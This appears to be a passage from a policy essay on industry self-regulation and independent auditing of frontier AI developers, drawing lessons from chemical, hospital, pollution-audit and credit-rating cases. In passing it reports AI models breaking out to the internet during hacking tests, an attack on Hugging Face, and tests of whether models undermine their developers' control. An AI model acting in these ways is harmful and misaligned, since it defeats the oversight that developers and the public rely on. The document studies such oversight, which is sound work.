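The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker sanctions. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

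In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made the Responsible Care programme compulsory for its members. It had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run programmes but let them choose their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves, and no outside check was required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

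King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's toxic emissions from federal records and weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they were. Then they predicted what a plant of that size and line of business would emit. They used the difference between actual and predicted emissions to measure how dirty each plant was for its type, and tracked how it changed each year.

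Firms that joined were already dirtier than comparable firms, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was about 0.045 standard deviations a year, measured among similar plants. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members contributed little to the acceleration. After the programme began, the yearly reduction in emissions grew by roughly 11 percentage points among non-members and 2 among members.

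The study is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power, because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members did. Emissions are only part of safety, and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. A possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the damage from routine pollution falls on other people.

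King and Lenox think some firms used membership as a "smoke screen". Membership made careful and careless firms look alike, and a member sued after an accident could tell the court it had followed accepted practice. The industry responded to criticism by replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, an industry spokesman said in The Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes need impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

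### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals allow a direct comparison of private and state inspectors. To receive money from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, a hospital generally has to satisfy either a federally approved private accreditor or a state agency. Lam and colleagues compared the two groups in the *BMJ* in 2018, using data on about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. Commins reports in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* that 1,063 of the 4,400 hospitals relied on state inspectors and 3,337 had private accreditation, including 2,847 accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor.

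| Outcome within 30 days | Private accreditation | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The difference in readmissions met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but the small difference in medical deaths, which Healthcare Dive also reported, did not. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, according to Crist. Joint Commission hospitals did no better than those with a less well-known accreditor.

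Pellegrini (2019), writing for the American College of Surgeons, replied that 135 of 170 published analyses favoured accreditation or certification, and that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. His second point is fair. The count is less persuasive, because it gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and journals are more likely to publish positive findings. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, also found mostly favourable results, with 15 studies reporting better clinical outcomes and five reporting no benefit. But several of those studies compared hospitals that met an accreditor's standards well with hospitals that met them badly. These comparisons suggest that the standards identify good hospitals, but don't show that private inspectors do more for patients than public ones.

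Lam's study had no group of uninspected hospitals, so it can't show whether inspection works at all. Hospitals also choose their inspector, and those that choose the state are often small and rural, a difference that statistical adjustment may not fully account for. Despite these limits, the result modestly supports people who distrust agencies, because handing inspection to private bodies did no visible harm, but it doesn't support the expectation that private inspectors would be much better. Private inspectors may also be reluctant to punish hospitals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals had kept their accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's requirements.

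### Sanctions and a shared fate

Chemical companies had a shared fate too, so that clearly wasn't enough. King and Lenox explain the difference by comparing them with a fishing community, whose members run out of fish if they catch too much. Chemical companies that pollute suffer only if the public notices and blames them, so their association can protect them with better publicity as well as cleaner plants. AI developers are in a similar position for most harms. They may share a fate more literally if a model could escape everyone's control, but a developer that thinks this unlikely, or thinks its rivals will take the risk anyway, has little reason to hold back.

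Unlike Responsible Care, INPO had an informed outsider who could impose a penalty. The outsider matters because companies dislike punishing a colleague who may judge them next year, and may be too keen to punish a rival. King and Lenox suggest that independent certifiers, campaign groups or the press could fill this role instead of an agency, provided that they can find out what each company is doing. King and Lenox could do their own study only because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions. Researchers have no comparable public record of dangerous tests at AI companies, so they would struggle to tell whether an industry code for AI had made any difference.

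Frontier developers share one of the nuclear industry's advantages, in that there are few of them. But they lack its protection from competition, so it is more expensive for any of them to follow a demanding rule alone.

### The AI bodies that exist

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, published in December 2023. Experts nominated by national standards bodies wrote it. It requires a company to set up a management system for AI, which involves adopting a policy, assigning responsibility, assessing the risks to the business and the effects on other people, choosing controls, auditing itself and correcting the problems it finds. A company can hire an outside certifier to check that it meets the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly visits, and a certifier can withdraw one. Anthropic announced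 its certification in January 2025.

The outside check makes ISO/IEC 42001 stricter than the original Responsible Care, but it has the same gap. It prescribes procedures and leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, and no test for whether one could help build a biological weapon. Two developers with very different views of that danger could both pass, so long as each assessed it and followed its own procedures. (AIUC-1, the standard linked to insurance, has more specific tests, but it is mainly for businesses that sell or use AI agents.)

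The Frontier Model Forum focuses much more directly on catastrophic risks. The leading developers founded it in 2023, and its *Our mission* lists its main concerns as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum identifies good practice, supports research and helps members share information. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board.

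By mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside evaluations and commit money for three years. These conditions for joining are sensible, but the published criteria contain no rule for expelling a member and no standard that a particular model has to pass.

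On 4 December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed a new set of safety pledges, the ten Dumfries House Principles. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

The most ambitious plan is for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

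The government was supposed to supervise the body. Li Jia (2026), writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, recounts that a draft White House order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the developers to agree among themselves first. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

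FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business because American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to be members. Membership in a purely private AI authority would be voluntary, so a developer could leave and release its next model immediately.

| Body | Who checks? | What can happen to a company that fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories | Its own testers and inspectors | The product loses the mark, and with it many buyers |
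| INPO | Its staff and engineers from other plants | Embarrassment, then possibly the federal regulator |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Expulsion in theory |
| Hospital accreditors | Their own inspectors | The hospital may lose Medicare money |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier the company hires | It loses the certificate |
| Frontier Model Forum | No published procedure | No published expulsion rule |
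| Planned Standards Authority | Probably outside auditors it certifies | Undecided |

A private standards body without legal powers could still influence developers if others relied on it. An insurer could refuse to cover developers that broke the body's rules, and a bank or government department could refuse to buy from them. If the body's founders want it to resemble INPO more than Responsible Care, they could also let it publish a failed test or send the results to a government without asking permission each time.

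### Writing the rules for one's rivals

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Developers of openly published models have particular reason to worry, because a reasonable-sounding rule that developers must be able to switch off a model after release would put them out of business.

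Standards committees have excluded rivals before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued, and a jury found that the steel makers had broken antitrust law, which forbids companies from conspiring to restrict competition. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which the law tripled. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote-packing as protected lobbying, even though many governments adopted the code.

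The case shows that incumbents can capture a respected private body in an afternoon, and that a court can punish them for it. A body can lower the risk of capture by letting outsiders vote, publishing its reasons, and writing rules about what a model does instead of how its maker distributes it. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations would go further and forbid AI companies to pay for the writing of standards, though companies could still fund the testing equipment. None of this removes the conflict entirely, because if openly published models really are more dangerous, even a fair standard will hurt the people who publish them.

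Antitrust law may also stop developers from doing things that would make everyone safer. Sharing a software flaw or publishing a testing method is unlikely to cause trouble. An agreement to delay releases or limit training is much riskier, because it restricts what competitors sell. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Each company is legally free to slow down on its own, but if they agreed on a timetable, a customer or a rival could sue, and a safety motive might not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

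Expelling a member is also legally risky, which is partly why the chemical association was so gentle. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a group of competitors may usually expel a member if it has a reasonable justification. Judges are more suspicious when the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. A body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might well fit that description if buyers and insurers came to demand its certificate, and withholding the certificate would become legally riskier as it became more valuable.

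Government supervision is the usual way to avoid antitrust liability. Fixing commissions jointly would normally be flagrantly illegal, but in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let brokers do it because Congress had given a federal agency authority over the rates. By dropping government oversight, the three developers have given up their best claim to similar protection. People who want to keep officials out could instead leave the penalties to companies that don't compete with the developers. If a standards body only publishes its findings, and each insurer or customer decides for itself whether to deal with a developer that failed, there is no agreement among rivals to punish anyone.

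## Auditing, and who chooses and pays the auditor

Insurers, customers and standards bodies can only penalise a careless developer if somebody finds out what it is doing. That is an auditor's job. How much anyone can rely on an audit depends on five variables:

- who selects the auditor
- who pays
- what the auditor gets to see
- who decides what the public may read
- what happens to the company after a bad finding

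Even in an open audit, which the company can't veto, it could choose a friendly auditor, show it very little and ignore its report.

Audits examine the company, whereas model tests examine only its product. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do, using versions of the model and its raw reasoning that OpenAI supplied. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Such a test can reveal a dangerous ability but gives little evidence of how carefully OpenAI runs its own experiments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, another evaluator, has an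 interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more work inside developers, but the timing of the attack supports it.

Audits also differ from the certificates they may lead to, and from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could defeat the biological safeguards on one of its agents with a single prompt, and required entrants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A bounty is a cheap way to find flaws, but the company decides what people may test, and if nobody claims the prize, the public can't tell whether the safeguards work or people just gave up.

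### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required the more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The board could close a factory that broke emissions limits and disqualify an auditor who lied.

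Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group hired auditors as before. For the other 233, they changed the rules in several ways:

- Each factory got an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
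- Independent engineers back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings by returning to the same chimney or pipe soon afterwards and measuring again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the actual level. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory. Many auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest auditors.

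The factories with the new auditors also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which were most at risk of punishment by the board. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment of auditors for its audit scheme.

A made-up example shows why it matters who chooses the auditor. An auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for nine more years, so failing the developer could cost it $9 million. If a false pass has a 1 in 20 chance of coming to light, the penalty has to exceed $180 million to deter the auditor from giving one. If somebody else assigns the auditors, an auditor doesn't lose future work by writing a harsh report, so a far smaller penalty is enough. Back-checks also help, because they make a false pass more likely to come to light.

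Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, they couldn't fully separate the effect of each. Their scheme would also be hard to apply to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model would deceive its maker. The scheme still relied on the state, because the law required the audits and the board could punish violations found in them.

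In a companion experiment at many of the same factories, the same researchers roughly doubled the number of government inspections, and average emissions barely changed. Their explanation is that the extra inspections went to factories chosen at random, while the board's inspectors had already been concentrating on the worst polluters. If so, the result doesn't show that private auditors work better than government inspectors.

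### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when a whole financial market uses the old Gujarat system. The agencies rate bonds by how likely they are to be repaid. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Regulators also increasingly wrote ratings into their rules, so that many pension funds and banks could hold only highly rated securities.

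By the 2000s, a bank that had bundled risky mortgages into a new security could show it to several credit rating agencies and hire the one that looked likely to give the best rating. Weil observes that this put competing agencies under pressure to be lenient. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. It later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

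Another cause was that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall nationwide at once, a mistake that many investors made with their own money. Better evidence on payment comes from the 1970s, because Moody's started charging issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's started charging them too, its ratings rose to match.

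The agencies paid little for their mistakes, and only years later. Standard & Poor's settled claims by the federal government and several states for $1.375 billion in 2015, seven years after the crash. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan much like Gujarat's, in which a board would have assigned an agency to rate each complex security. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

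### METR at Anthropic

AI developers still choose their own auditors, but in autumn 2026 two of them began to let auditors see much more. In September Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with that access.

The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for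 the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), which quotes the terms.

This comes close to an open audit, although METR publishes its methods and conclusions more freely than its evidence. It is much weaker in how the auditor is chosen and what happens after the findings. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they can order it to change. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

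Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It has received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

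The social ties are a weakness, and an accounting firm would have to remove anyone so close to a client from the audit. The financial argument is less convincing. METR doesn't depend on a fee from Anthropic, so it has less to lose from a harsh report than a rating agency did. It published some harsh reports in October and November.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. One of them, the consulting firm Accenture, also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see.

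### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo is examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training.

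Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff, each of whom OpenAI had to approve, get six weeks with a few models and a selection of tests, transcripts and safety documents. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees the text before publication and may ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce can say whether the cuts affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused.

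Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction excludes some of the most important cases, because a developer usually runs its most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. A public report limited to released models could miss another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also lets a company keep an employee's account out of the report when no document supports it.

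Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

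Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says it falls well short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an audit, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That seems right, because Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI safer but will give the public little more reason to believe that it is safer.

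| Arrangement | Who selects? | Who pays? | What access? | Who controls publication? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Chimneys and waste pipes | The auditor reports to the pollution board | Possible closure |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The same | The same | Possible closure |
| Rating agencies before 2008 | The seller of the security | The seller | What the seller supplies | The agency, once hired | The seller may try another agency |
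| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free use of models | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR, apart from narrow redactions | Nothing automatic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models and records for six weeks | Transluce, after redactions, for released models only | Nothing automatic; a board committee gets the full report |

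### What METR found

METR's access helped uncover a break-in before the October agreement began. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for signs that its models had reached the internet, and disclosed three break-ins. Staff noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts, and these revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026) and found nothing else as serious.

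METR also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR a fuller version than it gave the public. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

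Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, people who read only that report could not have known that it gave too favourable an impression.

This review came before the new terms. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence but couldn't check the evidence itself.

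METR saw much more for its next review, which concerned AI's role in speeding up AI research. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below 2 but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the figure was to 2.

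METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it said it was relying on what it expected of future models. METR's report may have hastened the announcement, but METR had no power to require it.

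In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is METR's most important number, but readers can't check it and have to trust that METR interpreted the evidence correctly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

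### AVERI's plan for better audits

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, wants to make such audits routine. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that develops auditing standards and methods but does not aim to become a large audit firm itself. Its donors include the AI insurer AIUC and some current and former employees of frontier developers.

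*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check a developer's safety and security claims, and its practices as well as its models, using secret information held securely. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and accept much of what the company tells them. Higher levels require more access and less reliance on the company's word. At level 4, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out deliberate deception, which might be enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced.

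The levels would help an insurer or customer who now sees only that a developer has had an "independent evaluation". That phrase covers both METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and METR's work inside Anthropic. Transluce is doing something similar by reporting how its working conditions compare with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Brundage thinks insurers, investors and large customers could create demand for audits even if no law requires them. This should appeal to people who distrust regulators. But a buyer that just wants a certificate for its files may be happy with a lenient auditor, as many buyers of mortgage securities were. Insurers have a better reason to demand rigour because they pay the claims.

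Developers could copy Gujarat by paying into a common fund and letting an outsider assign auditors at random from a qualified list. Only their own reluctance prevents this. The main practical difficulty is that the list would be short. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a random draw might often produce the same few people, and a mistake in METR's methods could affect the assessment of both companies. Legislators could also require the audits and license the auditors, but that would give government officials a role again.

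### Researchers who do not ask permission

An outside researcher who tests a public model without the developer's consent can avoid the problems of selection and payment. But she has no access to internal records, and she may lose her account or face a lawsuit. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to make. In the United States, she also risks liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and copyright law, which restricts breaking digital locks. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed in 2023 that its image generator would reproduce scenes from films.

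In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing their findings, and a technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts. Universities or another independent body could vet applicants, which would keep out criminals posing as researchers without letting the developer choose its own critics. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

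Progress since then has been patchy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI's trustworthiness from the rules on digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't fix. The Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and research on whether a chatbot encourages suicide may not count as security research.

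Private promises have gone further. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any developer can adopt. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act commits its signatories not to sue independent evaluators who test their most powerful models in good faith. Under the code, a developer can normally ask an evaluator to hold back a finding for no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission organised the process in which independent experts drafted the code, and it uses the code to judge whether signatories comply with the law.

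A statute could protect researchers everywhere without creating a new agency, since a judge could dismiss a suit that met its conditions. It would need to protect their accounts as well as the researchers themselves, because a researcher who can't log in can't study the model. Even a perfect safe harbour wouldn't give her access to the developer's internal work. She can discover that a released model helps people make weapons, but the public needs an auditor with access or an employee who speaks up to learn that a developer is running badly sealed tests.

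### What should stay secret?

Publishing everything an auditor learns would be dangerous. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Details of these vulnerabilities could be used by hackers or by a future model trained on them. Each auditor is also another place secrets can leak from, and METR had two security incidents in 2026.

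Security researchers usually tell the company about a flaw first and publish after a fixed delay, often 90 days. OpenAI's agreements also allow it to request delays. A delay makes sense when the company can repair the flaw, but it does little good when the finding is that managers ignored a warning. If the delay lasts longer than the model stays in use, the report will come too late to matter.

Trade secrets raise a different problem because the company benefits from calling something a secret. An auditor who has seen the redacted passage can at least judge whether the company's reason for withholding it is sound. In a March 2026 review, METR examined five redactions by Anthropic, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. The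 November redactions were far more damaging because they removed the evidence for the main finding.

Anthropic defends withholding the evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, and it probably has some merit. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full report anyway. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for not publishing the evidence doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private.

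He has a good case, because a committee could question the figures without publishing them. But confidential access for officials is not enough by itself. Federal Reserve examiners had recorded 31 unresolved problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023. Depositors knew nothing about them, and the examiners didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

People who don't want to rely on politicians or officials could copy Gujarat's back-checks instead. A second evaluator, not chosen by Anthropic, would recheck a random part of METR's work with the same access and publish whether it agreed. The secrets would stay inside the company, and readers would no longer have to trust a single organisation. OpenAI's four assessors don't check one another's work in this way, because each examines something different.

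## Private verifiers licensed by the state

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and OpenAI chose all four of its assessors. Some people want to give such checks a basis in law without having a government agency carry them out. Under their proposals, the state would license private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check developers, and would give developers a legal reason to submit to the checks.

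The idea comes largely from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry has to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulators write and enforce the detailed rules.

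Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made the scheme voluntary and rewarded developers for joining with a liability shield. A government commission would license private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer that wanted a certificate would pick a body, which would audit it once a year. While the certificate lasted, the shield would prevent anyone from suing the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that, according to Weil, has since turned his proposal into model legislation.

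The argument for Ball's version depends on four claims:

- Government agencies know too little to write good rules for frontier AI.
- Private verifiers that compete with each other can know enough.
- The threat of losing their licences will keep verifiers honest.
- A liability shield will attract developers without making them less careful.

### Do agencies know too little?

Ball himself worries less about what agencies know than about how slowly they adopt new technology. He concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able experts, but he thinks whoever oversees AI will probably need to use AI to do it. He also thinks Congress may not fund the work. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces limits on AI chip exports. Both parties support the limits, but the bureau is short of money and relies on outdated computer systems.

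He also expects many industries to try to capture an AI agency. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and an agency with power over the whole technology would give them a single place to lobby for restrictions. The fear is reasonable, given Stigler's example of the railways, which benefited from limits on the loads that competing lorries could carry.

But Congress could also underfund the commission that licenses the verifiers, and the same industries could lobby the commission to license only the strictest ones. Ball tries to reduce this danger by letting the commission approve applicants, investigate them and revoke licences, but giving it no general power to make rules. These narrow powers make the commission less attractive to capture, but it may also employ too few experts to notice that a verifier has become careless.

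### Can competing verifiers know enough?

METR's work at Anthropic is encouraging because a small private team found weaknesses that the public could not see. A private verifier can also pay better salaries than a government and build its own AI tools for testing models. Ball imagines some verifiers specialising in openly published models or in robotics. A trusted verifier could pass safety information between rival developers who fear that talking directly would break antitrust law.

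Few people have the necessary expertise, however, so several verifiers could compete for the same few dozen, at least for the first few years.

In a passage Ball quotes, Hadfield and Clark expect companies to compare private regulators by "cost and efficiency". Competition on those terms would be harmless if the government could measure each regulator's results. For self-driving cars, it could count the crashes per million miles and revoke the license of any regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often.

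Catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose legislators are willing to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per developer per year, and a lax verifier with five clients lets the chance rise to 1 in 1,000. After ten years, the probability that none of its clients has caused a catastrophe is

0.999^50 ≈ 95 per cent

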